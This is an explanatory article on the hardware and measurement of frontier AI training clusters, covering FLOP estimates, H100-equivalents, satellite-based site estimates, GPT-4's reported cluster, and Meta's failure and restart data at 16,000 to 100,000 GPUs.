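# Frontier AI Training Clusters: From 10,000 GPUs to 100,000 and Beyond

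## What a training cluster is and how its size is counted

A training cluster is a group of computer chips connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one AI model at the same time. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia sells most GPUs. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei design competing chips, which people loosely call GPUs too. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 chips. By late 2026 the two largest American sites each have the computing capacity of more than a million Nvidia H100s, a chip about three times as fast as those used to train GPT-4.

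A bigger cluster lets a developer train a bigger model, or train the same model faster, so people treat cluster size as a rough measure of who leads in AI. US export controls on chips to China also target cluster size. But developers publish few figures, so outsiders estimate the rest, and sources may use different units, such as chips or megawatts.

### Why one model needs thousands of chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

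Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many operations, and a single H100 running at a realistic pace would need about 46,000 years.

Large models also need many GPUs because a single GPU has too little memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes. The parameters alone would fill 25 H100s, leaving no room for the working data of training.

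Developers therefore split the job in two ways, usually both at once. They spread each copy of the model over a group of chips, and they run many such groups side by side on different pieces of text. In each training step, every group processes its own batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and distance to move each parameter to reduce that error. The groups then exchange their gradients over the network and average them. Every group applies the same averaged change, so the copies stay identical for the next step.

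In synchronous training, every chip has to wait for the slowest one at each step. If 99,999 chips finish a step in two seconds and one takes three, the step takes three seconds and the other chips sit idle for a third of that time. Chips fail often on large clusters, and a failed chip can halt the run until software or an engineer replaces it and reloads the last saved copy of the model.

Engineers also pack the chips in AI data centres as tightly as they can, because GPUs need fast links to exchange gradients and short links carry more data. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Links between racks are still much slower than links within one. In the rack for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with other GPUs in the rack and 0.45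 with the rest of the cluster, according to Nvidia.

### Cluster, site and fleet

News reports often use "cluster" for three different things. Strictly, it means chips that can take part in the same training run. A site is a data centre campus. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware under a common hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. The buildings may not share a network, and the owner may use them for experiments, training or serving users, so a site's total is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there.

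*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an "AI supercomputer" as a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. Because definitions differ, two databases can list the same site at different sizes and both be correct.

A training run can also span several sites. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that developers would mostly keep each run at a single site for another two years, since the largest sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure. It was not confident, because spreading a run across sites lets a company use spare power wherever it finds it.

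A lab's fleet is every chip it can use, owned or rented, at all its sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the chips a lab uses from the chips it owns, and the two can differ a lot. For example, Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses them. A lab uses its fleet for research, training and inference (running finished models for users), so a lab with a million chips may give a tenth of them to its biggest training run.

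Fleets and clusters both matter when comparing developers. A flagship lab is a developer whose best model is at or near the top of the field when released. A fast follower reaches a similar level some months later, usually with less computing power, or compute. A company can move between these categories over time.

### From chips to training compute

The size of a run follows from the hardware by multiplication:

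**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × effective training time × seconds**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's own arithmetic while the run is going. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Effective training time is the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress rather than being stopped after a failure. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out an earlier version without effective training time, and many estimates still account for lost time within utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%.

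A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, with no time lost, performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the number of GPUs multiplied by an H100's peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, and the utilisation. With 100,000 H100s, the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends on them. For the larger cluster, 30% utilisation gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 50% gives 3.8 × 10²⁶. At 35% utilisation, losing a tenth of the scheduled time to failures lowers the result to 2.4 × 10²⁶. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend at the time of that analysis continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

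A chip's peak speed depends on whether it stores each number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, because arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones, but both figures assume sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and that, as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use. Without sparsity, the speeds are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. Using the 8-bit speed in the formula instead of the 16-bit one doubles the estimate for the same 100,000-chip run to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak speed it refers to.

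### Counting from the model's side

The same total can come from the model and its data. For each token, a model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out the gradient costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The word "active" is there because of mixture-of-experts models, in which large parts of the network are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 200 billion for any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to what the 10,000 H100s supply in the example above. Using the full trillion in the calculation would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is five times too high. The cluster still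 has to hold all trillion parameters in memory.

Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published the architecture and token count, because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation. The result is still approximate because the rule omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and the omitted part grows with the length of the text.

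The rule also fits pre-training better than post-training. Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns from text and other data, and its tokens are easy to define. Post-training covers the later stages that shape what the model can do and how it behaves, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. The model has to generate these attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and many of the attempts may teach it little. Memory speed often limits this work more than arithmetic speed does, so the 35% in the earlier example may not apply. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning in a separate column, and anyone comparing two published totals has to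 check whether both include it.

### H100-equivalents

Chip counts were a tolerable measure of cluster size while most developers bought the same chip, but they no longer are. Nvidia rates a Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs at 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 5 quadrillion per GPU without it. That is about 2.5 times an H100, so 10,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 25,000 H100s on this measure. The product names add to the confusion. A "GB200" is a module with two GPUs, and a "GB200 NVL72" is a rack of 72. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who speak of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs.

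Clusters with different chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips in a cluster, without sparsity, and divides by the speed of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It chose 8 bits because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use that format.

Other formats give other ratios, as Nvidia's own figures for three generations show (speeds in quadrillion FLOP/s per GPU, without sparsity):

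| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | H100s, by 16-bit | H100s, by 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Rating chips by 8-bit instead of 16-bit speed doesn't change how many H100s a Blackwell chip counts for, but it more than doubles the figure for Rubin, because Nvidia put most of the new chip's gains into low-precision arithmetic. The 8-bit figure also depends on the number format. Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell, handles 8-bit floating-point numbers as fast as Blackwell, but by the 8-bit integer speed that Nvidia lists, it would count for less than a fifth of an H100. These choices can greatly affect policy arguments. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if no chips reached China by export or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much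 AI compute made in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips were rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

The H100e is based on peak speed, which leaves out a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the H100e throughout, notes that it omits memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software, among other things. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, counts as about 0.15 H100e, but it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. The H100e overstates the H800, which Nvidia made for China with roughly the H100's arithmetic speed but a slower network connection. The H800 counts as one full H100e even though synchronous training depends heavily on the network. It is also doubtful whether Huawei's chips reach their rated speed. The H100e is a decent first measure of training capacity for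 chips of similar design, but it gets worse the more the chips differ.

### How outsiders estimate the size of a site

A modern AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph the rows of large fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use this equipment to estimate a data centre's computing capacity. They count the cooling units and fans, then estimate cooling capacity with a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From that they infer IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. (The whole facility typically needs 20 to 50% more power than that.) They divide IT power by the power per chip to get the number of chips, then multiply by the speed of each chip to get the total computing capacity.

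A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for instance, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure listed in a permit document.

Permits are the other main source. Backup generators need air-quality permits, and the applications often give the number of generators and their capacity, and sometimes include blueprints. Company statements and Elon Musk's posts about xAI's sites also help. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

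The power figures are fairly good. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true value, and its other estimates were 77 to 118% of the reference figures. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy because the analysts tuned the model on the same reference data. Misidentified equipment can also cause large errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic. The method does not work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

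Estimating compute from power is less reliable, because analysts often have to infer which chips a site contains from what its owner has been buying. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can support about 69,000 H100s, after allowing for the rest of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 350,000 H100e. A wrong guess about the chip generation can therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of five, and the risk is greatest while a new chip is arriving. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had Rubin racks running in November 2026. Compute per megawatt also varies between chip designers. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less compute by Epoch AI's estimate (818,000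 H100e against 1,019,000).

Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips, or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists that site at 199,000 H100e and names Google DeepMind as the user, with the label "speculative". Rental deals between labs and cloud companies are often secret.

Estimates for training runs have wider margins of error than estimates for sites. Epoch AI grades its figures for individual models as confident, likely or speculative, meaning that the true value probably lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

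## GPT-4 in 2022: about 25,000 A100 chips

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published the number of chips used to train it, the length of the training run or the total FLOP. The available figures come from a leak and from outside estimates.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published the leak in July 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because rivals could replicate it, and gave the details to paying subscribers. The numbers soon spread through copies such as *GPT-4 Tokens*. According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilisation, using about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

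A year later, SemiAnalysis's *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gave the same total compute and run length but only about 20,000 A100s. That many chips would have needed 40 to 44% utilisation, well above the range in the original leak. The higher count is the one now repeated as fact, for example in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on export controls from the Washington think tank CSIS. That paper dates the training to 2023, the year of release, but *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an independent cost estimate, places it in 2022.

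Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The close match with SemiAnalysis is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI also relied on secondhand reports and its notes cite SemiAnalysis for the amount of training text. Pilz and colleagues think OpenAI likely used a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa.

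### Rebuilding the total

An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them can reach 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 95 days (8.2 million seconds) at 34% utilisation, they perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low ends of both ranges, 90 days and 32%, give 1.9 × 10²⁵, and the high ends give 2.4 × 10²⁵.

This calculation needs no separate factor for effective training time, because the 34% already accounts for time lost to failures, which SemiAnalysis described as unusually frequent.

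Estimating the compute from the model's size and training data gives nearly the same answer. According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for each token, and it trained on about 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both sets of numbers come from the same leak, so the match shows only that the leaked figures are consistent with each other.

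The leak also describes how OpenAI split the model across the chips. Eight GPUs in a server shared the arithmetic of each layer (tensor parallelism). Fifteen such groups worked in sequence, each holding a different block of layers and passing its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). One copy of the model would therefore occupy 120 chips, and 25,000 chips would hold about 200 copies.

An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at the same precision, so GPT-4's cluster equals roughly 7,900 H100e. In practice fewer H100s could match it, because an H100 can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 does not support. Patel and Nishball compare H100s running at 8 bits with A100s running at 16, which makes one H100 equal to about six A100s and the whole cluster equal to about 4,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that 8,192 H100s could do GPT-4's pre-training in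 about 55 days. That would require 56% utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak, or 28% of their 8-bit peak, which is more typical.

Published cost estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they count different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the run itself cost $40 million, including electricity and the hardware's loss of value during the run. SemiAnalysis estimated $63 million by assuming a rental price of about $1 per A100 per hour. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates half a billion dollars for the whole project, based partly on leaks about OpenAI's spending in 2022. The $800 million was the main barrier for would-be competitors in 2022, because few companies could rent 25,000 connected A100s.

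### The 10,000-GPU class

Over the next two years several companies built clusters of 6,000 to 16,000 GPUs and trained models of roughly GPT-4's size on them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described one of the earliest in detail in a 2024 paper on MegaScale, its system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. The company reported 55.2% utilisation when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 A100s, and said this was up to 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. Pilz and colleagues list a MegaScale production run among the largest Chinese training runs known by March 2025.

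ByteDance's 55% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 34%. ByteDance measured speed while the cluster was running, on a model that doesn't use a mixture of experts. The GPT-4 figure is a three-month average that includes stoppages.

The H100 then allowed smaller clusters to train models at GPT-4's scale. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, on up to 6,144 H100s at 41 to 42% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which those chips could finish in about 84 days without interruption. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, using nearly twice GPT-4's compute. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that every model released so far was still roughly at GPT-4's level because nobody had yet put far more compute into a single model.

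### The same number of chips in 2026

Nvidia's engineers have since run an internal mixture-of-experts model on 12,288 GB300s, the Blackwell Ultra generation, matching the number of chips in ByteDance's cluster (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*). The model has 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active for each token. The cluster reached 13.0 exaFLOP/s, or 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip, counting only the model's own arithmetic.

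At that speed, GPT-4's 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 19 days. The table compares the three clusters on that same job.

| | GPT-4, 2022 | MegaScale, 2024 | Nvidia test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 25,000 A100 | 12,288 A100 | 12,288 GB300 |
| H100e | about 7,900 | about 3,900 | about 31,000 |
| Useful speed (exaFLOP/s) | about 2.6 | about 2.1 | 13.0 |
| Useful speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | about 105 | about 172 | 1,060 |
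| Share of 16-bit peak | about 34% | 55% | about 42% |
| Time for GPT-4's arithmetic | 90 to 100 days | about 118 days | about 19 days |

Each GB300 did about ten times as much useful work as an A100 did in GPT-4's run. Only the GPT-4 column includes time lost to failures, so the real gain is somewhat smaller. The GB300 reached only about 21% of its 8-bit peak, so a much faster cluster can have a lower utilisation figure.

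Fan and colleagues also measured how much speed the chips lose as the cluster grows. They first gave each GPU one sequence of about 8,000 tokens per step, so that a larger cluster processed more text at each step. Each chip kept 98.2% of its speed when the cluster grew from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs. In a harder test, they kept the total text per step fixed and spread it over more chips. Each chip then kept 91.7% of its speed when the cluster doubled from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs.

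The efficiency comes largely from transferring data while the GPUs compute. In Nvidia's method, each GPU permanently stores only a small slice of a layer's parameters, typically one 64th, and collects the rest from other GPUs in its rack just before it needs them. The parameters don't depend on the calculation in progress, so a GPU can request them early and keep working while they arrive.

Pipeline parallelism, which GPT-4 reportedly used, has a different weakness in that every stage must wait for the slowest one. When Fan and colleagues split a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, into four stages, the last stage needed 20% more computing time than the average. The new method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast on 256 to 1,024 GPUs but used 29 to 48% more memory.

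### What a benchmark of 83 seconds leaves out

MLPerf Training, a set of industry benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons, compares how quickly different systems train the same models to a fixed quality target. In the v6.1 round of November 2026, Nvidia used 10,240 GB300s to finish the DeepSeek-V3 test, based on a model with 671 billion parameters, in 1.38 minutes, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1* by the German hardware news site Hardwareluxx. The test took 1.53 minutes on 8,192 of the same chips, so 25% more chips gave about 11% more speed. Google took 1.70 minutes with 8,192 of its Ironwood TPUs.

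Software accounts for part of the progress. NVIDIA reported that the best time on 8,192 GB300s in the previous round, in June 2026, was 2.02 minutes, so the same number of these chips became about a third faster in five months.

An 83-second run is too short to train a useful model. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* points out that the language model tests cover only part of the training. MLCommons (2026) described the run in one of its smaller tests as a "representative sliver of end-to-end training". The results show how fast the chips, network and software work together when nothing breaks, but not whether a cluster can keep running for weeks.

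Patel and Nishball suppose that each GPU's network link fails once in five years on average, which would give a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs its first failure after about 26 minutes. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,240 GPUs would lose a link about every four hours, and an 83-second run on it would have a failure about once in 190 attempts. A 19-day run on 12,288 GPUs would have about 130 failures. If each failure took up ten minutes, the run would lose about 21 hours, or 5% of its time, not counting failures of the GPUs themselves.

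The same caution applies to Nvidia's figure of 13 exaFLOP/s. Fan and colleagues took the median speed over stretches of ten steps, so an occasional stoppage would barely affect the result. To check that their method trains a model properly, they trained a far smaller one, with 32 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using 256 GPUs. Its error on held-out text stayed within 0.16%, on average, of the error from a run with the standard method.

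### What 10,000 chips can and cannot do today

A developer with about 12,000 GB300s could repeat GPT-4's pre-training in three to four weeks, allowing for stoppages. It could also train a model with many more parameters than GPT-4. Training Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two weeks at the measured speed. The result should be much better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved since 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips.

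The 12,288-chip Nvidia test cluster is too small for the largest training runs. Running for 90 days without stopping, it would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times GPT-4's total. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take this cluster more than 13 months. Today's biggest sites have many times its capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already complete 23 GPT-4-size runs a month, compared with about one and a half for the Nvidia cluster.

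A developer that owns only this cluster also has to run its experiments on it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, once failed attempts, tests and fine-tuning are included. For a model of GPT-4's size, that means 23 to 76 days of computing, compared with 19 for the final run alone, and the cluster could not serve users during that time.

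## Meta: from 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3 to 100,000 for Llama 4

Meta has published details of training jobs on about 16,000, 32,000 and 98,000 Nvidia H100s. Few developers publish anything comparable, and because all three jobs used the same chip, Meta's papers show what changes as a cluster grows. Each chip ran about as fast in the largest job as in the smallest. The hard part was keeping the cluster running, because a failure in any one part could stop the whole job.

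### Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs

Llama is Meta's family of language models, which outside developers can download and run. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta set a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and chose the model's size to fit it. To do this, it trained many small models on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, found the best balance between parameters and text at each budget, and extended the trend by a factor of 3,800. The estimated optimum for the full budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens of text.

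The cluster had about 24,000 H100s in one building, and the run used up to 16,384 of them. Meta split the model much as OpenAI reportedly split GPT-4. Each copy ran on 128 GPUs, and 128 copies trained in parallel on different text.

Within a pod of 3,072 GPUs, every GPU could send data at full speed at the same time. Eight pods filled the building, but the links between them could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could generate, an over-subscription ratio of 1:7. Meta's software therefore kept the heaviest traffic inside a pod.

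Each GPU did about 430 trillion useful operations a second (43% of its 16-bit peak) when the job used 8,192 GPUs, and 400 trillion (41%) when it used 16,384. Meta kept the amount of text per step fixed, so each group of GPUs had less to process in the larger job. In a late phase with much longer texts, utilisation was 38%. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16,384 GPUs would need 67 days of uninterrupted running to complete the budgeted computation.

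Meta logged 466 stops in a 54-day stretch of the run. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

When a failure forces a restart, the job resumes from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and the cluster repeats any work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but the GPUs pause during each save. To shorten these pauses, Meta built storage that could take in 2 terabytes a second, with peaks of 7.

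Effective training time stayed above 90%, so lost time averaged under 17 minutes per stop. Software handled almost all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times.

Other problems slowed the run without stopping it. Some machines ran slowly instead of failing, which made them hard to spot, and the heat of the day changed the cluster's speed by 1 to 2%. When all the GPUs paused at once, for example to finish a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

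### Fewer failures per server at 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had an effective training time of 95 to 97%, better than Llama 3's on half as many chips. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, so overall it failed only a little more often than Llama 3, about once every two and a half hours.

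At that rate, the 678 interruptions on record correspond to about 72 days of running. The table sets their causes beside Llama 3's.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs | Later job, 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal links (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
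| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Numerical errors, silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 97 (14%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

(The shares come from the counts. Meta's Llama 3 report prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which does not match its own count of 148.)

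The later job used about 2.7 times as many GPU-days, so faulty GPUs interrupted it at roughly an eighth of Llama 3's rate per GPU-day. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to earlier work on specific faults and a policy of quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. Memory faults then became the largest cause of interruptions. A firmware bug that locked solid-state drives into read-only mode caused some of the new problems with PCIe devices.

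Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, caused few interruptions but took the most effort to trace. Meta traced all 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of the model's 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above 10 million.

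ByteDance got similar results on a smaller job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports effective training time of up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. So a well-run cluster of up to about 32,000 GPUs can restart the whole job after each failure and lose only a few percent of its time.

### A network across several buildings

At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, not counting other equipment, and Meta's engineers concluded that a cluster of this size has to occupy several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network that joins them. Switches connect the racks within a zone, the zones within a building, and the buildings to one another. The links between zones and between buildings are over-subscribed at 1:2.8, which gives them two and a half times the relative capacity of the 1:7 links in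 Llama 3's cluster. Meta can add buildings one at a time until the network holds hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the scale of its later Prometheus site.

Extra capacity does not remove the delay caused by distance, however. The delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times that within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building or zone, because the GPUs running it exchange data constantly. Only the exchange of gradients between copies, which tolerates delay better, crosses between buildings.

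These exchanges are collective operations, in which every GPU in a group takes part. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which these operations took 22 to 47% of each training step when groups of GPUs split the work within each layer.

Most developers use NCCL, Nvidia's software library for collective operations. NCCL copies data into a staging area on the sending GPU, sends it in small pieces, and copies it again at the other end. The two sides also exchange short messages to confirm that the receiver is ready, and the total time spent waiting for them becomes significant over a link with 30 times the delay.

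Meta wrote its own version of NCCL, called NCCLX, which moves data straight from one GPU's working memory to another's. On its own, this flooded the network switches with data, so NCCLX also limits how much can be in transit at once, with higher limits for GPUs that are farther apart. According to Si and colleagues, NCCLX shortened each step of Llama 4 training by up to 12%. They also cut NCCL's memory use almost in half, from about 10 of each H100's 80 gigabytes.

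Some faults appeared only at full scale. Above 64,000 GPUs, a queue for new connections overflowed and the system dropped some of them without an error message. Meta found this by using ordinary servers to imitate GPUs. With 3,072 of these servers, it can simulate the start-up of a 96,000-GPU job.

A damaged link can also keep working at reduced speed, which lowers utilisation but leaves effective training time unchanged. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 GPUs exchanging data on a fixed schedule and cut the link capacity of one GPU by 50 to 88%. The whole exchange slowed to the pace of the bad link. Recalculating the schedule to route around it made the exchange up to 7.1 times as fast. The prototype had only 8 GPUs, so the method remains unproven on a large cluster.

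Meta's papers don't make fully clear how many GPUs trained each Llama 4 model. Si and colleagues report memory measurements for Llama 4 pre-training on 64,000 GPUs and mention production runs on up to 100,000. The only detailed test near 100,000 GPUs is a short experiment by Salpekar and colleagues on a model with several trillion parameters and no mixture of experts.

### Why 100,000 GPUs might train less than half the time

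If a cluster restarts completely after every failure, a larger cluster loses more time, because failures come more often and each restart takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart at several sizes, but measured each only once because repeating tests on this many GPUs was too expensive.

Finding a replacement for a failed machine can take up to five minutes if the job releases all its GPUs and requests a new set from Meta's scheduler. Keeping a few spare servers ready removes most of that delay.

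Next, the GPUs have to re-establish their connections. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the time grew twelvefold while the number of GPUs grew sixfold. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX made start-up as much as 11 times as fast at 96,000 GPUs, where standard NCCL needed more than four minutes. The 200 seconds seems too long by comparison, since Meta measured it with its own customised library, but the elevenfold gain probably applies only to setting up the main group that contains every GPU, and the 200 seconds to setting up all the connections.

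Loading the software and the checkpoint takes about the same time at any size. But the first training step after a restart takes about 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step, because the system has to prepare data and compile code.

A restart takes up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, even after Meta's work to shorten it. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. If each restart took 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes would remain for training, or 44%.

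The calculation leaves out the work that the cluster has to repeat after each restart, and including it would lower the figure. It also assumes that a failure occurs every 18 minutes, even during restarts. If the cluster instead trained for 18 minutes between failures, it would be training for 18 of every 28 minutes, and the figure would rise to 64%.

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) uses a fuller formula that includes repeated work and the time spent saving checkpoints. With 18 minutes of running between failures, 10-minute restarts and one-minute saves, the formula gives at most about 49%, reached by saving roughly every nine minutes. So 44% is a reasonable estimate if the 18-minute figure is right.

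### Where the 18 minutes comes from

The 32,000-GPU job suggests a much longer interval between interruptions. At its rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster with 12,500 servers would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they do not explain why it differs so much from the rate in their own job.

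It probably comes from an earlier study of Meta's research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) projected an average of 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours (about 14 minutes) for one on 131,072. Scaling the projection to 100,000 GPUs gives 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not cite the study, so the match is only suggestive.

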